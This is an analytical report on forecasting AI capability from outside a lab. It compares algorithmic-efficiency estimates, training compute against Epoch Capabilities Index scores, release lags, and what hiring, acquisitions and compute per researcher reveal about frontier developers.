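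To estimate the yearly gain, Ho and colleagues took the rise in capability among leading models and subtracted the part that extra compute explained. The remainder was 0.297 units a year. Dividing this by the slope from the Llama models converts it into compute:

yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the slope. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold gain per year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold gain. The researchers are suspicious of the higher figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

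Other estimates differ just as much. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the cheapest model to reach each capability level. A 2024 Epoch AI study of 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the pretraining compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed most of the estimates and also listed a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

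| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, median capability level | 16× | 2–200× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 2–50× |

Both MIRI figures are shown with the range that MIRI researcher Aaron Scher gave for his overall guess of 20 times a year. His range and Anson Ho's are 80 percent intervals, and the others are 95 percent intervals or the spread between model families.

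*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. They come from the 2024 study, a guess by Dario Amodei, and the falling price of running models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall for different reasons. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the study's growth rate up to nine times too fast.

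Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's method measures how quickly a follower can match a capability someone else has already reached. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which greatly reduces the compute it needs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger BERT model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation doesn't help the leading developer in the same way, because it has no stronger model to copy.

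OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, shows how large these gains can be. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3, or roughly one seventieth of GPT-4's, and scored 137 on the ECI, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Under the Llama slope, GPT-4 would have needed about 14 times more compute to gain those 11 points, so the total improvement was about a thousandfold in 2.4 years, or 18-fold a year. The figure leaves out the compute of OpenAI's larger models, which could probably supply text for training gpt-oss-20b. The model also uses more compute when it runs, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

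### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Using a yearly multiplier also means assuming that better methods help small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models with older and newer designs. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

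The researchers estimated a 3,360-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.2 times a year, for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, based on extrapolation. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounted for 72 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from the better balance of parameters and data that Chinchilla introduced. For small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware.

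The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about large runs extrapolates by a factor of 100,000. The analysis also leaves out post-training and takes its figure for better data from other studies. But if it is even partly right, some of what analysts record as algorithmic progress comes from using more compute. An analyst who gives a small developer the same yearly multiplier as a large one would then overstate the small developer's effective compute.

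Better data is the other likely explanation for the high estimates. Anson Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs are not different enough to explain a gain that large. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on training data. Capabilities also kept rising in 2025 even when training compute grew little, which fits an improvement in data better than a scale effect.

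### How the uncertainties compare

Outsiders know the growth of training compute much more precisely than the growth of efficiency. Epoch AI's range for compute growth is four- to sixfold a year, or 64- to 216-fold over three years, so the top is only about three times the bottom. Anson Ho's range for efficiency growth is 2- to 50-fold a year, or 8- to 125,000-fold over three years, so the top is more than 15,000 times the bottom.

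For a single model, the FLOP estimate can add more uncertainty than the unknown efficiency. A "speculative" FLOP estimate covers a factor of nearly a thousand, while the range for efficiency covers only a factor of 25 for a run that finished a year after the models in the comparison. A "confident" FLOP estimate covers a factor of 9, so in that case the unknown efficiency matters more.

Efficiency also varies between developers at any given time, which a yearly average hides. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month apart in mid-2025. GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute and scored three ECI points higher, a gain equivalent to doubling compute on the Llama slope. By this measure, OpenAI's methods were about ten times as efficient as xAI's. Ho and colleagues warn against reading the gap as progress over time, since a fivefold gain in one month would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244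 million times, in a year.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, although GPT-5 probably used less training compute. Under the Llama slope, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 22 times more training compute to match GPT-5 without a change in methods.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. After that, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and took a hundredth as much additional compute.

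In an example from Epoch AI with round numbers, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance by still spending $2 million on post-training but only $20 million on pretraining. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments. Testing is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

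This advantage could not last because, by one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and any further increase would be a large part of total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction was right, since the reported figure for Astra, just under 10²⁷ FLOP, is about four times the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

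A model's training compute can also leave out some of the compute that contributed to it. A developer can distill a large model into a smaller one by using the large model to write training data. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, its reasoning model from April 2025, from GPT-4.5. If so, some of the compute behind GPT-4.5 improved later models without appearing in their totals.

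### Large runs without a clear lead

Grok 4 had the largest known training run when xAI released it in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its ECI score of 146.9 was almost the same as that of o3, a model three months older, and about two points below the trend for leading models at the time. Transformer quotes Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

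xAI's own models suggest that its post-training improved more than its compute did. Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 139.1. Grok 4 used only about 10 percent more and scored nearly 8 points higher, while by the Llama slope the extra compute was worth less than half a point.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. Meta used Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models it released in April 2025. The best of these, Maverick, scored 133. DeepSeek-V3, released just over three months earlier and trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had the same score.

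Epoch AI points out that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If methods stay the same, tripling compute adds about 4 ECI points. But the best score rose by 21 points between GPT-4 and o3, so most of the improvement in that period came from better methods and data.

### The larger models of 2026

Developers returned to larger runs in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview probably took between 5 × 10²⁶ and slightly more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, took the lead on the ECI with a score of 162.5.

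GPT-6 Astra followed in September with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is 16 points above GPT-5, with about ten times the compute. By the Llama slope, compute accounts for about 9 of those points, a much larger share than between GPT-4 and o3. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of research and "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

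Scaling up compute therefore seems to have improved capability again, though the overall pace of progress hardly changed at first. Epoch AI found that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A trend line fitted to models up to June 2026 gives about 165 on Astra's release date, one point below Astra's score. If compute was contributing more than before while overall progress stayed on trend, other sources of progress were probably contributing less.

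Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, broke this pattern. It scored 174, while the trend pointed to about 168 and the top of the 90 percent range was just under 174. Stewart and two Epoch AI colleagues point out that AI systems now help with AI research, which could speed up progress, but that one model is a single data point. Anthropic has not said how much compute the model used, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger run explains the jump.

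Smaller models have also stayed close behind. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, scored 161.6 in July, less than a point below Fable 5 and six weeks after it.

### How well compute predicts a model's score

The compute estimates for the models below do not depend on test scores, or at least draw on reported hardware. DeepSeek-V3's estimate comes from its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, and GPT-5's is a fifth of Grok 4's.

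| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 150.0 |
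| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | just under 10²⁷ | 166 |

A straight line fitted to these eight points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, rises about 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute and explains about half of the variation in scores. Its typical error is about 10 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace. A line based on release date alone fits better, explaining about four-fifths of the variation with a typical error of 6 points, though eight hand-picked models can't settle much.

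Release date predicts scores only because compute, methods and data have all kept improving, so a trend based on dates can't predict a slowdown in any of them. Outsiders can estimate compute a year or more ahead from chip orders and building sites, but they don't learn of a new training method until a model comes out. Suppose growth in the training compute of frontier runs fell from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales are growing. Based on the Llama slope, compute would then add about 4 points a year instead of 6.

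For this reason, compute is probably the best single physical measure outsiders have of where the whole field is heading over several years. It also helps identify which companies could attempt a frontier model, though DeepSeek-V3 showed that a developer can get close with much less compute.

Compute is a poor guide to which of two current models is better. The ECI's 90 percent intervals, of about three points for Grok 4 and nine for GPT-4, are wide enough to blur many comparisons. Rankings also depend on who does the testing. Epoch AI's updated method gives a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. But according to a summary quoted by Willison (2026), Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by five points at launch on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), and only equaled OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By Globaia's count, the ECI lead has passed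 from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023.

Compute is even less useful for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, but the correlation for one benchmark was 0.46. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general capability suggested on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves recognizing places in photographs. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, three points behind Fable 5.1.

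New benchmarks are especially hard to forecast. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues rated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as far beyond the best models. They warned that their method probably overstated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had scored well enough to show where the curve turns upward. About ten months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98 percent on Tier 4.

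### The record of forecasts based on compute

The best-known forecast of this kind is the "bioanchors" model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could match human abilities, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, with a median date of around 2050.

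Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. At 2.5 years, that is a 16-fold saving over a decade. At the 8.4 months estimated in Epoch AI's 2024 study, it would be about 20,000-fold. The gap equals more than four years of growth in the compute used for frontier training runs. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that her forecast date may have been more than a decade too late for this reason, and Cotra has since moved it, probably to the 2030s. It is too early to judge the forecast itself, but one of its main inputs, the rate at which methods improve, was much too low.

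The arrival of reasoning models caused a second large error. Before them, the leading ECI score rose by only about 6 points a year, even though training compute was growing quickly throughout. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144, but Fable 5 scored 162.5. An analyst who had known the FLOP of every run in advance would still have missed most of the difference.

Ho and colleagues also tried to detect the change statistically. The best fit was a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. Their method is prone to false alarms, though. On simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

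### From a site's opening to a public release

A new data center affects the best public models only after a delay, because developers must first bring the chips into service, run pretraining and post-training, and test the model. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example, though OpenAI has not published the dates of its training run.

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Abilene site, about as many as the first two buildings hold. The first building opened around the end of September 2025 and the second around December 24, so the run probably didn't reach full size before the end of the year. It would then have needed two to four months. Artificial Analysis lists Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date of its most recent training data, as April 2026. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, about eight months after the second building opened and eleven months after the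 first.

*GPT-6*, a web page that tracks news about the model, quotes a TIME article from August 26 in which customers were already previewing Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just briefed officials in Washington about it. OpenAI therefore had a working model at least a week before the release. It can't have had the finished model much more than five months before the release, because the training data runs into April.

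Other models have taken a similar time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations. The public got Fable 5 two months later.

At 14 ECI points a year, a five-month lag amounts to about 6 points. Public scores can therefore understate the capability a developer already has by about 6 points, even when it releases everything it trains. By the Llama slope, a developer would need more than four times the compute to gain that much with unchanged methods.

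Some developers never release their largest models, or release them only to a few customers. Outsiders may then see a large site that used enough electricity for a long training run, but no new product. A failed run would look the same to them as one that produced a model the company was using to write training data or to help its own researchers.

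## Hiring and acquisitions

Outsiders can use chips and power to estimate how much computing a developer can do, but not what kind of model it wants to build. Its hires and acquisitions give some clues about that. The evidence is anecdotal, because no published study seems to have tested whether hiring or acquisitions predict how good a company's later models are. Epoch AI tracks only five leading developers, so there are few cases to test.

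### Job advertisements

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They found job advertisements most useful for spotting new projects. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build the camera system of a battery-powered portable product. It also had 21 openings in chip design, while Anthropic, which was not designing its own chips, had none. The chip openings revealed little new, because OpenAI had already made its chip deal with Broadcom.

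Both companies were also hiring for reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of training compute. Anthropic wanted people to build realistic settings in which models practice long tasks, and OpenAI wanted researchers to train models with simulators and self-play. This suggests that both were working on agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Anyone who applied in March would have started too late to contribute much to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, so the openings were probably for later models.

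Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent of OpenAI's. Companies hiring this many salespeople expect more customers and will need more chips to serve them.

Job advertisements are a poor guide to the scale of training. Research made up only 7 percent of OpenAI's openings, or about 50 jobs, when the company was probably still training GPT-6 Astra, its largest run ever. Lindsay's Newsletter's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* similarly found only seven research openings across OpenAI's ten named research teams. It offered three explanations: the teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting privately, or the research phase was over. The newsletter leaned toward the last explanation, which fits badly with OpenAI's account of Astra as the result of years of research. One advertisement may also lead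 to ten hires or none.

### Meta's new lab

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a poor reception. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The shares carried no votes, according to Fortune (2026), but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run its new AI lab. Meta also offered researchers at rival labs pay packages typically worth $200 million over four years. By the end of June it had reportedly hired at least 14, mostly from OpenAI.

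Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis post from July, argued that Meta was buying what it had lacked when it trained Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Behemoth used chunked attention, a shortcut that splits text into blocks and stops the model from looking back from the start of one block into the previous one. This makes it hard for a model to reason at length, and Meta lacked the tests to notice the problem in time. Meta had also switched to data from its own web crawler midway through training, and struggled to clean it. Scale sold training data and had a team that specialized in testing models, so Meta's deal with Scale could help with both problems.

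| Inference in July 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| The new hires would help Meta catch up in reasoning | Meta released Muse Spark, a reasoning model, in April 2026 |
| The Scale deal would fix Meta's data problems | Meta overhauled its data selection, and in May 2026 assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks |
| Meta's training compute would rival OpenAI's | Meta's lab had 57 percent of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates |
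| The hires would have a chance to build the best open-source models | Meta did not release Muse Spark's parameters, and two open Chinese models beat it on most benchmarks |

The inferences about reasoning and data, which both concerned the direction of Meta's research, held up best. The evidence on openness is mixed, because Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, described the Muse family as open source by September.

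Outsiders first saw a model from the lab ten months after the deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* described it as the first step in a series of larger models. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had closed the gap with the leading models in one release. But Muse Spark scored 1,427 on a benchmark of office work by agents, compared with 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

In July 2026, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues tested the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (2026). They put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already replaced, and did not expect Meta to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of the year, even if all went well. On October 12, Meta announced a model with state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks in *Muse Wonder* (2026). If that counts as parity, Meta reached it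 slightly ahead of the forecast, 16 months after the Scale deal.

The hires do not fully explain the recovery, since Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods while its chip supply grew. But Meta already had 100,000 H100s for frontier models when it trained Llama 4, so a chip shortage was probably not the main reason Llama 4 disappointed. An analyst who tracked only Meta's chips would have expected too much of Llama 4 and would have had little reason to expect a change of course in 2025.

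Some deals of this kind fail. Meta ended an arrangement with the startup Virtue AI in 2026, and a spokesperson said it "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

### SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), agreed to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, for $60 billion in 2026. According to The Decoder, xAI had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding and was losing staff. In March, it hired two former Cursor executives. In April, Cursor announced that it would train its models on xAI's Colossus computers because a lack of compute had held it back.

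SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July and pitched it more as a tool for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). An analyst could have predicted this emphasis about three months earlier from the partnership, or four months earlier from the two hires. The takeover closed too late to help, on August 14, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

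Grok 4.5 improved on earlier Grok models but did not match the best models. On DeepSWE 1.1, a coding benchmark, it scored 53 percent, compared with 70 percent for Claude Fable 5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. Cursor also had to withdraw Grok 4.5's scores on Cursor's own benchmark because some of the company's code had accidentally ended up in the training data.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from combining the two companies. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, already rivaled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding and cost much less per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor had built an earlier model by adapting Kimi K2.5, a Chinese developer's model. SpaceX may therefore have bought a skill that Cursor already had, partly thanks to another developer's pretraining.

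Analysts could not have estimated the size of Grok 4.5's training run from the takeover. They learned only at release that SpaceXAI had used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

OpenAI has made smaller purchases to improve Codex, its coding agent. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Ona, whose technology gives agents a place to work on long tasks (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex*). Most of OpenAI's rivals also wanted agents that could work for longer, so the deal gave little evidence of how OpenAI's research differed from theirs.

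In November, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. Codex users were already using two of Pierre's tools, so the purchase came too late to predict the product. 吕 (2026) reported in *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* that a product lead for Anthropic's Claude Code left for OpenAI on the day of the announcement. Both moves suggest that OpenAI wants a larger share of the coding tools market, but neither is evidence of a better model.

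### Buying training data

Developers also buy reinforcement learning tasks, each with an environment for the model to work in and a way to check the result. Kan and colleagues report that labs pay $5,000 or more for one good coding task, and that three of the largest suppliers, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

Purchases of training tasks may predict a model's future skills better than most hires do, because the tasks go directly into training. Kan and colleagues attribute Anthropic's strength in coding partly to its buying coding tasks more aggressively than anyone else. But Anthropic's engineers had also been writing such tasks themselves for over a year, and skilled researchers may matter as much as the data. Outsiders can also learn a supplier's total revenue more easily than what each customer bought.

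Meta's case is easier to follow because it makes the tasks itself. In late May 2026 it announced an organization in which about 3,000 engineers would write tasks full-time. Mechanize, a supplier that pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year, expects each of them to produce one good task a week. At that rate Meta's engineers would write about 150,000 tasks a year, which would cost $750 million at $5,000 each. Meta has also started recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, because recordings of real work help engineers write realistic tasks.

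Meta's next models were better at the work these tasks teach. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported gains in coding and agent work in early September, and Muse Wonder followed in October. The new tasks may have helped, but Meta also credited lessons from months of customer use, and an organization announced in late May had little time to influence a September release.

### Researchers who change employers

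News of a researcher's move usually gets out within days, but its meaning is often unclear. Fortune (2025) reported in June that SignalFire, a venture capital firm, had found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for them. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The moves came before Anthropic's success, but the engineers may have joined because they could already see that the company was doing well.

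Moves by individuals are even harder to interpret. The researcher Luke Metz left the startup Thinking Machines to return to OpenAI in 2026 and was at Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). An analyst who treated each move as a sign of which lab had the best prospects would have changed their mind within months.

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Zero G Talent, a recruiter's blog, took this as a sign of Anthropic's direction, presumably toward more work on biology. Jumper had not said what his job would be.

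Departures can also come too late to be a warning. Albergotti reported in September 2026 that Andrew Tulloch, one of Meta's best-known recruits, had put off leaving until the company launched its Muse models. Two months earlier, Kan and colleagues had written that they would be much less optimistic about Meta if its top researchers left. Meta released Muse Wonder a month after the news, but Tulloch had probably been there for much of the work on it, so the release does not show that his departure was harmless.

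Some hires do indicate the scale of a company's computing plans. In April 2026 Meta recruited three people from the team that obtains computing capacity for OpenAI, one of whom had quit by July. The hires suggest Meta was planning to expand its own capacity, though permits and satellite images of its sites are much better evidence of how much.

### Compute per researcher

Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta's lab would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". The ratio is simple:

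compute per researcher = lab's computing capacity ÷ number of researchers

Outsiders have estimates of a lab's computing power but seldom of its research staff, because labs rarely publish how many researchers they employ. Outsiders can still calculate how small Meta's research staff would have to be for Zuckerberg to keep his promise. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimate of 996,000 H100e for Meta's lab at the end of 2025.

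| Rival lab | Compute, end of 2025 | Most researchers Meta could have per 100 at the rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 63 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 84 |

The comparison with OpenAI is probably too strict, because OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research and development. If Meta's lab had used nearly all of its compute for research, it could have employed about 110 researchers for every 100 at OpenAI and still had more compute per researcher. Epoch AI's range for Meta's lab is also wide enough to change which lab had more.

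Estimates of Meta's compute per researcher from public staff figures depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. Dividing 996,000 H100e by the 14 recruits known by June 2025 gives about 71,000 each, while dividing by the 3,000 engineers who now write training tasks gives about 330. Neither group is a fair count of the lab's researchers, and the staff figures come from different dates, but the true ratio is probably between these two results.

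A low headcount is weak evidence of a small effort, because a lab may also keep its staff small on purpose. A month after setting up the lab, Zuckerberg told investors that the best team for frontier research is the smallest one whose members can each understand the entire project, according to The Stack.

Spending on star researchers is a poor guide to computing capacity. An offer of $200 million over four years is $50 million a year, enough to rent about 4,300 H100e at the $1.34 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta. If all 14 recruits had accepted such offers, they would have earned $700 million a year in total. Renting 996,000 H100e at the same price would cost about $11.7 billion a year.

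With a reliable headcount, the number of chips per researcher could show whether a lab's researchers were likely to be waiting for chips. It would not show how many chips the lab used for the final training run, and it rises when a researcher quits even if the number of chips stays the same.

AI agents make the ratio less informative because they do a growing share of research work. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents has soared. He also covers an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once, which, working around the clock, would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Epoch AI's test found that AI could not yet automate AI research, so labs still need researchers, but each researcher can now direct many more experiments. The chips that run agents are also counted as researchers' equipment,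 so a lab that replaced staff with agents would appear to be giving its remaining researchers more compute. A lab may also advertise fewer research jobs because agents are doing some of the work.
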